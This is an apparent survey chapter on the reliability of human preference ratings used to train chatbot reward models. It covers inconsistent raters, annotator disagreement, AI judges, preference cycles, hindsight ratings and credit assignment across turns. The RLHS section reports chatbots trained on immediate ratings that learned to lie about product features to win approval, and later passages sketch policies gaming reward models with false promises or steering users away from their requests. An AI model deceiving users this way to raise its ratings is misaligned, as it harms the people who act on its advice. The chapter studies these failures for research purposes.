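*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the original dataset, which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two candidate replies at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues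 chose a slider partly because it records how strongly people feel, but they acknowledge that it is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's scores.

Some PRISM participants happened to score nearly the same exchange more than once, although PRISM was not designed as a repeat test. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of exchanges in which the prompts were nearly identical and the same person gave both scores. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly answer to "Hello".

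Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better, so the 19.9% doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves about identical material. Requiring the same model as well left 44 pairs. Because this filtering started from the inconsistent pairs, it can't show how often people gave an identical reply a similar score.

A robustness check in the same paper raises further doubts. It covered far more pairs, 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, and found 55% of them inconsistent. Loosening or tightening the threshold barely changed that figure, even when the prompts had to be identical. If the figure measured unstable judgement, it should fall as the material becomes more alike. It probably stays high because the larger pool contains competing replies to the same message, which participants scored side by side to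 tell them apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not match the earlier turns of the conversation, even in the 44 closest matches, which share the same prompt, reply and model. One participant scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 and 50, but both scores might be sensible if the chatbot's advice had been better in one conversation than in the other. "Hello" is a more convincing example of inconsistent scoring because it usually opens a conversation, so there are usually no earlier turns to explain the difference.

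#### Four possible causes

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The person has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it. Besides the greeting, this group includes an accurate answer about burying a geocache, which one person scored 89 and 15.
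- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** The person forms an opinion on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time. A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54. It can come across as balanced or as evasive.
- **Measurement artefacts (4 cases).** The person misreads the reply or misunderstands the task. One chatbot merely repeated the user's message, and the same person scored this 47 and 1.
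- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case).** The person cares about the subject but hasn't reached a firm view. A reply that agreed with a political statement received 63 and 85.

These numbers don't show how common each cause is in preference data, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Someone who scored a greeting the same way every time would not appear in the sample for that greeting. The researchers also assigned the causes by reading the exchanges, without questioning the participants. They could think of no reason to prefer one ordinary greeting to another, so they classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. As they acknowledge, a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

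#### Ratings of harm

The paper's other evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between replies. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In 240 of 673 cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by at least 15 points. But in 392 of the 673 cases, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better test of consistency, and for those pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

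Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased in one direction, so averaging won't remove it. But they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random sets of that person's ratings, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same topic would look inconsistent. The finding doesn't show that unreliable judges are lenient, but it is a reason to check what happens when a developer drops or down-weights judges.

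#### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that statisticians already have tools for unreliable answers. A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model illustrates the idea:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma\big(\lambda_k(r_i-r_j)+\delta\big).$$

The number $\lambda_k$ measures how closely judge $k$ follows the common scores, and $\delta$ is the advantage of the reply shown first, here $i$. A judge with $\lambda_k=0$ ignores the scores.

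They accept that such models exist but argue that the four causes need different treatment. In their view, developers should exclude answers that reflect no preference, fix a confusing interface, and keep genuine preferences in the data. They add that ordinary noise models cope badly with errors biased in one direction.

The second point is weaker than the first, because a term such as $\delta$ can account for a directional bias once somebody has identified it. The stronger argument for their view is that a single vote can't distinguish a judge with no opinion from one who finds two replies equally good, since both choose A half the time. Telling them apart requires repeating the comparison, changing its wording or asking about the judge's reasons. A developer who only wants to predict votes may not need the distinction, because 50% is the right prediction in both cases, but it matters to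 a developer deciding whether to rewrite the instructions.

### Disagreement between people

Developers often treat a dissenting vote as an error and train on the majority. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) challenged this practice using two datasets of single-reply comparisons. Ignoring slight preferences, they found opposing choices in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. The replies came from older models, so the exact rates may have changed.

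Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and requests open to more than one reading to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other obvious faults contributed to only 14% and 24%. They conclude from this that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than mistakes.

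The causes are plausible, but the data don't fully support the conclusion. Each person judged each pair only once, so a vote for the shorter reply could reflect a lasting preference for brevity or a passing mood. In the opening table, two different people agree 68% of the time in all three groups. To establish that people differ, researchers need to show that each person's repeated judgements agree more often than different people's judgements do. PRISM offers some support for lasting differences, since Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed.

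Disagreement is a problem for reward models that don't account for it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one reply about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. One large public reward model gave its preferred reply an average probability of 84% where people agreed on a winner, and 76% where most people had called a tie. One possible remedy is to train on each reply's share of the votes, known as a soft label.

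How much people agree also depends heavily on the task. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary programming prompts but on only 40% when the prompts included a particular user's requirements. The 40% figure comes from only 24 items, and the judges had to take someone else's viewpoint. Some admitted to skimming long replies. These problems may also affect judgements of whole conversations, which involve even more reading and often a stranger's goals.

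### AI judges that contradict themselves

A language model can return the same verdict every time it receives the same text, so repeating a comparison exactly may reveal little about the model. Researchers have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the replies, or ask for the judgement in another form.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to score single replies to benchmark questions from 1 to 5 and also to compare the replies in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the scores conflicted with the comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. That figure includes pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same score and then picked a winner, which could just mean that a five-point scale is too coarse. Having the judge use a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, reduced conflicts to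 14.9%.

Wang and colleagues also looked for contradictions among several comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B produced a cycle or a broken tie, in which A tied with B and B with C but A did not tie with C, in 15.2% of sets of five replies. The rate was 54.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Current judges may do much better.

Most of the violations were broken ties, which need not indicate confused judgement. If a judge calls a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.5, replies that score 0, 0.4 and 0.8 produce two ties and a winner, even though the scores put them in a consistent order. The method of comparison also created extra ties, because Wang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders, violations among sets of five fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement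 with verdicts that people had checked rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%, which suggests that an AI judge can become far more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

Agreement among several AI judges is equally weak evidence that they are right. On the personalised prompts in *From Feelings to Metrics*, three AI judges always agreed with one another but agreed with people only half the time, though the sample was again tiny. *PRISM-X* ran a larger test, in which GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile, and ranked the same four conversations as the participant. It picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, while participants' own ratings and rankings matched 68.8% of the time. Across all participants, though, its rankings implied almost the same relative strengths for the four models as people's rankings did.

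### Majority preferences that form a cycle

Contradictory majorities can arise even when every judge is consistent, as in the earlier example where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by two votes to one. Different priorities are enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose that three judges compare replies to a question about a minor burn. Reply A gives the most important step in one line, B explains the whole treatment, and C concentrates on warning signs. The judge who wants a quick answer ranks them A, B, C, the one who wants a full explanation ranks them B, C, A, and the one who worries about complications ranks them C, A, B. Single scores can't reproduce the cycle, because the margins around any loop cancel:

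$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

A two-to-one vote corresponds to a score margin of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If three such votes form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, matching them would require margins that total 2.08. But if a model gives each reply a single score, the margins around the cycle always total zero, so more data or a larger neural network can't make it match all three votes.

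Noise can produce cycles as well. If three replies are equally good and judges choose at random, a quarter of all sets of three comparisons will form one. Suppose instead that the Bradley–Terry model holds, with A beating B 80% of the time and B beating C 80% of the time. A then beats C about 94% of the time, and single votes on the three pairs still form a cycle in 7.5% of cases. Because the margins cancel, chance cycles run in each direction equally often:

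$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)=P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C).$$

In the burn example, the left side is 8/27 and the right side is 1/27. A developer can therefore collect new votes on the same three replies and check whether the cycle recurs in the same direction.

One person can also hold cyclic preferences without changing an answer. Someone who weighs speed, detail and caution equally, and picks whichever reply wins on two of the three, would reproduce the cycle each time the comparisons were repeated. Datasets with two replies per prompt, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, can't reveal cycles, and asking each person for a complete ranking rules out cycles in that person's answers.

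### A diagnostic procedure

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each judge's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per judge. The repeats should come in a later session if possible, and after at least 20 other items. For important datasets, they add reworded versions of 10–15% of the items. The rewording must not change the question's meaning, so "Is this accurate?" should not become "Is this accurate and complete?" Their most thorough version repeats 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and includes interviews about how judges interpret the criteria.

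For turn-level judgements, a repeat should show the same history as well as the same two replies. Some repeats should keep the original order and others reverse it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined a long delay with reversed order and found stable answers, though its participants rated how similar two replies were, not which they preferred. Stable answers in such a test suggest that neither noise nor order is a serious problem, but unstable answers could come from either. The study also included pairs of identical replies. In preference work, these reveal position bias if judges have to choose, because without bias the first reply should win half the time.

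| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| People switch on exact repeats, mainly after slight preferences | The replies are close, or people have no real preference | Collect more votes and allow "no preference" |
| People switch even when one reply is an obvious failure | Inattention or a misunderstood task | Check the instructions and the time taken |
| Choices follow the order of the replies | Position bias | Balance the order |
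| Choices follow the wording of the question | An unclear criterion or an opinion formed on the spot | Ask about specific qualities separately |
| People repeat their own choices but differ from one another | Different tastes or different readings of the criterion | Ask for reasons before averaging the votes |
| The same cycle returns in new votes | Several criteria that one score can't combine | Try a model that compares replies directly |
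| Answers change once people see later turns | A change of mind with a reason | Record both judgements separately |

Checking whether each person repeats their own answers isn't enough to settle the fifth case. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may give the same answer every time while judging different things.

The recommended number of repeats is enough to catch only very unreliable judges. A judge who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. If 5% of items are repeated, each judge also has to judge 400 items to supply those 20, which would take 67 hours for whole conversations at ten minutes per comparison. A developer collecting conversation-level judgements would do better to repeat a larger share of a small sample and pool the results across judges, which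 gives a usable average but no reliable score for each judge.

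## When judgements change as the conversation goes on

People who change their answer after seeing more of a conversation may have good reason to. Suppose a user rates a hotel recommendation 5 out of 5 when it arrives but 2 after the conversation ends. The user may have learned that the hotel has no lift, although the chatbot said it did. The user may instead have decided to drive and now needs a car park. Or the chatbot's last message may have been rude, and the user remembers little else.

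A reward model should handle each of these cases differently. If the hotel has no lift, the 2 is the better rating, because the recommendation was bad from the start. If the user has since decided to drive, both ratings are correct, because the user wanted different things each time. The model should favour hotels with parking from then on, but it shouldn't mark down the earlier reply. After the rude message, the 5 is probably the fairer rating of the recommendation, and a developer may need to correct the 2.

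### Ratings before and after the outcome

When people rate advice before acting on it, their ratings partly reflect how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings encourages a chatbot to raise users' expectations instead of helping them.

Suppose that buying a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the feature they need and −1 if it doesn't, and that buying nothing is worth 0. The television lacks the feature. An honest chatbot admits this, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one claims that the feature is there and leaves the customer 90% sure of it, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An immediate rating favours the lie, and a rating after delivery favours the honest answer. In symbols, the two ratings track different averages:

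$$\text{before: }\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid h)}\big[U(s)\big],\qquad\qquad \text{after: }\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is what the user gains by acting on the advice, and $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation $h$. The distribution $P$ describes the facts, which the chatbot can't alter by talking.

Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and giving people bad advice to see what happens is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and sees a simulated result before judging which of two services was better. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts if the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said.

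In the main task, the chatbot advised a customer on three products, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see the full product list, but the customer had to ask about it. Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, judged the service and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained small Llama models as the chatbots. They measured utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

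When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the training used judgements made with hindsight.

#### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned half of them to each kind of chatbot. Participants could ask about the price or the feature they needed, and they received prepared replies. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

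| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, well within what chance would produce with 100 people in each group, while their later ratings differed by more than a full point. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, people's first ratings also had no significant correlation with utility. Collecting more immediate ratings wouldn't have solved the problem, because the participants did not yet have the information they needed.

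This is strong evidence, but it comes from a favourable case in which a single fact settled whether the advice was good and people learned that fact within minutes. A conversation about a career or an illness may never reveal such a fact. The human study also used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It therefore tested the judgements rather than a reward model fitted to them, although the simulated experiments with a reward model showed the same pattern.

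Letting judges see how a conversation continued doesn't always help. In the teaching experiment by Lang and colleagues, it didn't produce a better teacher. This may be because the shopping chatbot could lie about a fact that the outcome later exposed, while the teacher had no comparable fact to lie about.

Later ratings also depend partly on luck. A chatbot that recommends a punctual airline has given good advice even if the flight is late, but an annoyed passenger may rate it badly. A reward model trained on many such ratings learns roughly the average outcome, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With only a few ratings for each kind of advice, the model may also learn the effects of luck.

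### What judges expect to happen next

Judges may consider the likely outcome even when they can't see it. The return formula introduced earlier assumes that people add up the rewards in the part they have seen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024) that this is rarely true. They describe an agent that has to reach a goal and loses one point per step. Two clips each show two steps, so both have a return of −2. In one clip the agent moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. The formula predicts an even split, but most people would presumably choose the agent that is getting closer.

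Their alternative is that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. For a conversation, this quantity is the optimal advantage:

$$A^{*}(h,y)=Q^{*}(h,y)-V^{*}(h),\qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}A^{*}(h^{A}_t,y^{A}_t)-\sum_{t}A^{*}(h^{B}_t,y^{B}_t)\Big).$$

The action value $Q^{*}$ is the expected result if the policy replies with $y$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $V^{*}$ is the expected result if it acts optimally from the start of the turn. The advantage, $Q^{*} - V^{*}$, is 0 for the best reply and negative for any worse one. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. In the two clips, the total regret is 0 for the agent that approaches the goal and 4 for the one that moves away.

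In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that this model fitted people's choices better than summed rewards did. The 2024 paper's experiments used computer-generated preferences in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. The case for applying the model to dialogue is therefore mostly theoretical.

#### What the fitted score means

If the score is a reward for one reply, the policy should maximise the sum of scores over the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow instead maximised the score of each reply separately, as if later turns didn't matter, and did not explain why. This makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the judges have already considered the later turns and the policy only has to pick the highest-scoring reply.

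Adding up scores that already include the future can reward a chatbot for prolonging a conversation needlessly. Suppose that the chatbot in the earlier example, which makes poor use of what users tell it, is scored on the chance of solving the problem. Answering at once scores 0.4. Asking a pointless question first also scores 0.4, and the answer that follows scores another 0.4, so the longer conversation totals 0.8 although the user is no better off. With advantages, each of these replies scores 0 because no better reply was available, so the pointless question adds nothing to the total.

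Comparisons between replies to the same history can't distinguish the two kinds of score, because $V^{*}(h)$ is one possible form of the history bonus. A developer who wants advantages has to add a convention, such as subtracting the score of the best reply from every score at that point in the conversation:

$$\tilde r(h,y)=r(h,y)-\max_{y'}r(h,y').$$

Knox and colleagues tried this shift in 90 small gridworlds. A policy that maximised the sum of the shifted scores behaved like one that chose the highest-scoring action at every step. Without the shift, policies that maximised the sum sometimes went wrong. The agent avoided finishing if it could earn a positive total by moving in a loop, and finished too readily if every loop lost points. A chatbot with the same fault would prolong conversations or end them too early.

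The shift doesn't make the scores accurate, and Knox and colleagues don't recommend it in practice. A developer confident enough in the regret model to use it could choose the highest-scoring reply each time. Even computing the maximum score would be difficult when the possible replies are too varied to search for the best one.

#### Whose continuation?

The optimal advantage assumes that everything goes right after the reply. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, consider judges who expect something less perfect. In their illustration, a judge compares two unfinished pieces of work, one of which has earned nothing so far but could lead to the best result. An optimistic judge prefers it and a pessimistic judge prefers the other. Their version of regret is

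$$\mathrm{Reg}(h,y)=V^{\pi^{*}}(h)-Q^{\mu}(h,y),$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy and $\mu$ is the policy that actually produced the text. A clarifying question from a chatbot that will misuse the answer therefore counts as a mistake, even if a better chatbot would have been right to ask it.

Kim and colleagues built a training method on this formula and report consistent gains on mathematical problems and human preference data, but they did not test it on conversations. The formula still suggests that two judges who agree about everything in the transcript may disagree in their judgements, however carefully they read, if they have different expectations of how well the chatbot will carry on. Their expectations might differ because one of them has used the chatbot for longer.

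In the shopping study, people who bought the wrong television were thinking ahead, but they relied on false information. A reward model fitted to their first ratings would learn the advantage they believed a reply had. Regret may describe well what judges are trying to assess, but that doesn't mean they assess it correctly.

### Turn ratings and the final rating

By the end of a conversation, people know more than they did at earlier turns, but they may have forgotten some of what was said. Psychologists have found that first and last impressions can both carry extra weight in an overall judgement. The effect of the last impression, known as recency, is stronger when people judge immediately afterwards.

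Smith and colleagues looked for it in chatbot conversations. Workers chatted with one of four chatbots for six turns, marked each reply as it arrived, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers fitted a linear regression,

$$R=\beta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{6}\beta_t x_t+\varepsilon,$$

in which $R$ is the final rating and $x_t$ is the rating of turn $t$. The coefficients $\beta_t$ were generally larger for later turns, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a possible recency bias.

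Their caution is justified, because workers with perfect memory could produce the same pattern. Every conversation began with "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings, which are hard to tell apart. If workers rated those replies partly at random, the regression would give the early turns small coefficients however well the workers remembered them. Later replies also show more about the chatbot as a whole, including whether it repeats or contradicts itself.

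#### A final turn that decides the outcome

*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how far turn ratings can diverge from the rating of the whole dialogue. A user asks a voice assistant for a taxi to work. The assistant asks for a time and then asks the user to confirm a fare of $50, and both replies are rated 5. The user says no and cancels, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges the card, and that reply is rated 1. The three turn ratings average 3.7, while the dialogue as a whole is rated 1.0.

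The worst turn left the user $50 poorer, with a taxi they didn't want, and a person with perfect memory would be just as angry. The example looks like recency bias because that turn was also the last. If the assistant had made the same mistake in the middle of the conversation and then refunded the money, the final rating might have been much higher because the outcome was better.

In another example from Bodigutla and colleagues, not taken from a real conversation with the live system, an assistant fails to book a restaurant table. The turn ratings average about 3.6, almost the same as in the taxi example, but the user gives the conversation an overall rating of 4. Bodigutla and colleagues describe this user as generous. Averaging turn ratings would score the two conversations about the same, although the overall rating is near the top of the scale for this one and at the bottom for the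 taxi example.

The same researchers trained a neural network on 3,129 conversations with Amazon's assistant Alexa to predict users' overall ratings. The network learned how much each turn should count, and it gave more weight to bad turns than to good ones. In the one long conversation whose weights they print, two replies rated 2 had similar weights, 0.087 at the third turn and 0.089 at the twelfth. In that one conversation, the quality of a reply mattered more than its position.

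Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, also found that the end counts for more. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had five outside annotators rate three replies in each conversation and then the conversation as a whole. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than the earlier turns did, and about 11% of the annotators' comments mentioned such a late success. But the purpose of these conversations was to find a film, and a suggestion succeeded when the user accepted it, so here too the end of the conversation was also its result.

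Conversations often received satisfactory ratings despite early failures, including 64% of those that took more than three exchanges to find a suitable film. Of the replies that annotators considered relevant, 96% came from satisfactory conversations, compared with 43% of the irrelevant replies. Ratings of single turns explained 58% of the variation in overall ratings, while ratings of whole-conversation qualities, such as whether the conversation achieved its task, explained 83%. This gap may be partly artificial, because the same people answered the questions about the whole conversation together, and asking whether the system completed the task is close to asking whether it did well. Only six of the 40 conversations were clearly unsatisfactory, so all these figures are rough.

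#### Who rates a turn, and when

Outside annotators may also judge a conversation differently from the user. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 conversations in which people brought their own questions to a human playing a search assistant. Both the users and outside annotators rated each turn and the whole conversation. When all three annotators gave a conversation the same rating on a five-point scale, the user gave that rating 62% of the time, compared with 71% for single turns. Merging the two highest ratings raised both figures to about 91%, so much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". But when the annotators split two to one, the user agreed with the dissenter about a third of the time, even when the scale was reduced to two grades.

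These older studies used early chatbots and voice assistants, or people playing the system, so any effect may be larger or smaller with current chatbots. More recently, for *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 115 people plan meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with chatbots, in Chinese, and rate all 8,060 replies from 1 to 5. The main dataset has no overall satisfaction rating for each conversation, so it can't show whether later turns count for more.

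These results show how much a turn rating depends on who gives it. When an AI judge had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the user's. The best judge without that information, running on the same language model, reached 0.21. Copying the user's rating of the most similar earlier reply reached 0.33. Much of what can be predicted about a turn rating may therefore be the user's rating habits rather than the quality of the reply.

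The studies also differ in what the raters knew, which makes their turn ratings hard to compare.

| Study | Who rated the turns | What they had seen | Who gave the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The person chatting | The conversation so far | The same person |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Experts | The turn, without having to track the conversation's progress | The user |
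| Siro and colleagues | Outsiders | Two earlier turns and the user's next message | The same outsiders |
| Chu and colleagues | The user and, separately, outsiders | The whole conversation | The user and, separately, the outsiders |
| Wang and colleagues | The user | The whole conversation | Nobody |

In the last two rows, people already knew how the conversation ended when they rated its first turn, so they could mark down an answer that had seemed fine when it arrived. Such ratings suit a developer who wants to know which replies really helped, but they would hide some of the change that comparing live ratings with a final rating is meant to measure.

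Researchers could separate the effects of memory and outcome on overall ratings by placing the same harmless mistake early in some conversations and late in others, while keeping the result the same. They could ask users for an overall rating immediately and again the next day. If late mistakes lowered ratings more than early ones immediately but not the next day, memory would be the likely cause and correcting for it would make sense. Without that evidence, a developer who automatically reduces the last turn's influence risks discounting the part of the conversation where the user found out whether the chatbot had helped.

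### Users who change what they want

Some apparent changes of mind only clarify what the user meant. Chu and colleagues labelled users' messages, and one of their labels covers revisions, such as when a user asks when the Olympics open and then adds that they meant the Winter Games. Another covers new requests prompted by a reply. For example, a user who asks for a book and is told about *Jane Eyre* may then ask where to buy it. Neither user contradicts an earlier wish. But a user who asks for brief answers and later complains that they lack detail has changed what counts as a good reply.

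Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested how language models deal with contradictions of this kind. They took stated preferences on five topics, had a language model write conflicting ones, and placed both in conversations of 100 turns. The tested model was supposed to follow the later preference. It did so more often when the earlier preference contradicted the later one than when the earlier one concerned something else, and least often when the user had stated only one preference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stating several preferences draws the model's attention to the user's preferences in general.

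The result is encouraging because a contradiction didn't confuse the model, but the models in this study are now old and the changes of mind were artificial. Real users may change their minds without saying so, and the experiment doesn't show how often they contradict themselves.

#### What the history explains

A reward model can follow a change of mind only if it can see it. Suppose that 90% of judges prefer a short reply before the user asks for more detail, and 90% prefer a long one afterwards. If the model sees only the latest question and the two replies, and the data contain equally many votes from each stage, it learns that people are evenly divided. Its average log loss is 0.69, no better than a coin toss. With the history as input, it can learn both preferences:

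$$\sigma\big(r(h_1,\text{short})-r(h_1,\text{long})\big)=0.9,\qquad \sigma\big(r(h_6,\text{short})-r(h_6,\text{long})\big)=0.1.$$

The average loss falls to 0.33. The judges were answering different questions, so they were not inconsistent. Only the remaining 10% of judgements at each stage need another explanation, such as noise or differences in taste.

Including the conversation history in the input doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for restaurant recommendations ten turns after the user had stated a preference. Its recommendations fit the preference in 7% of cases, but in 91% when a prompt reminded it to consider what the user had said. Newer models should do better, but a developer can check a reward model by reversing the stated preference in the history and checking whether the ranking of the two replies being compared also reverses.

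Even a model that reads the whole history will miss some changes. A user may lower their standards after a long struggle without saying so, or have expectations from earlier conversations that they never mention in this one. The kind of user information that helped the judge in the study by Wang and colleagues can fill some of these gaps. Preferences may also drift over months or years, which affects how much weight old judgements should get.

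Suppose the dataset contains both ratings of the hotel, the early 5 and the 2 given in hindsight, with the same history and reply as input. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict 3.5, which matches neither rating. If the dataset also records when each person gave a rating and what they knew by then, the developer can train on the later ratings alone or tell the model whether to predict an early or a late rating.

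A reward model trained on the later ratings still has to score a new reply before the outcome is known, so it can only estimate how such replies usually turn out. If the chatbot that produced the training data mostly told the truth about lifts, a reply that promises one will score well, and a policy can raise its score by promising lifts that don't exist. If the reward model were given the hotel's actual list of facilities, it could detect these false promises, as the buyers in the shopping study could once they knew the outcome.

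Following users' changed wants is also risky, because the chatbot may have caused the change. Someone who asks for a working program might settle for an outline after the chatbot explains at length why the program is too difficult. A judge who considers only the user's latest wish would count the outline as a success, while one who also considers the original request could notice that the chatbot had talked the user out of the program.

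## Dividing a conversation's rating among its turns

A rating of a whole conversation is one number, but many methods for training a policy need a reward for each reply. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each turn contributed. Most methods start from the assumption that the rewards for the turns add up to the rating:

$$R(C)\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(h_t,y_t).$$

This is the return formula again, except that a person has now supplied the total $R(C)$ and the reward model has to find the parts. The standard way to find them is least squares, which chooses $\theta$ to make the average squared gap between ratings and sums as small as possible:

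$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\Big(R(C)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(h_t,y_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Nobody labels individual turns, so the model learns their rewards from the ratings of whole conversations. This works only because the same kinds of reply appear in different conversations. If conversations that contain a certain kind of reply tend to get high ratings, that kind of reply gets a high reward.

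### Clarify or answer

This can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Every conversation has two replies, each either an answer or a clarifying question. The reward model values every answer at $a$ and every question at $c$, and the two replies' values add up to the conversation's rating. Users rate "question, answer" 5 and "answer, answer" 3. The second rating gives $2a=3$, so $a=1.5$, and the first then gives $c=3.5$.

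Now users rate "clarify, clarify" 2, which is reasonable, since they never got an answer. No pair of values fits all three ratings. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives

$$5a+c=11,\qquad a+5c=9,$$

so an answer is now worth about 1.92 and a question about 1.42.

| Conversation | Rating | Prediction from the first two ratings | Prediction from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify, answer | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
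| Answer, answer | 3 | 3 | 3.83 |
| Clarify, clarify | 2 | 7 | 2.83 |

Adding the third rating reverses the order of the two kinds of reply, even though the best conversation contained a question. A policy that followed the first fit would ask two questions and get a 2, while one that followed the second would answer twice and get a 3, so neither would produce the conversation that users rated 5.

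A question's value depends on the rest of the conversation. Replacing the first answer in "answer, answer" with a question raises the rating by 2, but then replacing the second answer too lowers it by 3. A reward model that takes the history as input can assign the two questions different rewards and fit all three ratings exactly.

### Why totals do not identify the split

With the history as input, the example has five unknown rewards but only three ratings, so many splits fit equally well. Here are two.

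| Reply | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question as the first reply | 3.5 | 0 |
| Answer after a question | 1.5 | 5 |
| Question after a question | −1.5 | 2 |
| Answer as the first reply | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer after an answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under both splits, answering after a first question earns 3 points more than asking a second one, but the splits differ in how they reward the first reply. This difference doesn't affect a policy that maximises the total reward, which would ask first and answer second under either split. A policy that maximises the reward of each reply separately would do the same under split 1, but under split 2 it would answer first and end up with a rating of 3.

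The general rule is that credit can move between a reply and whatever follows it:

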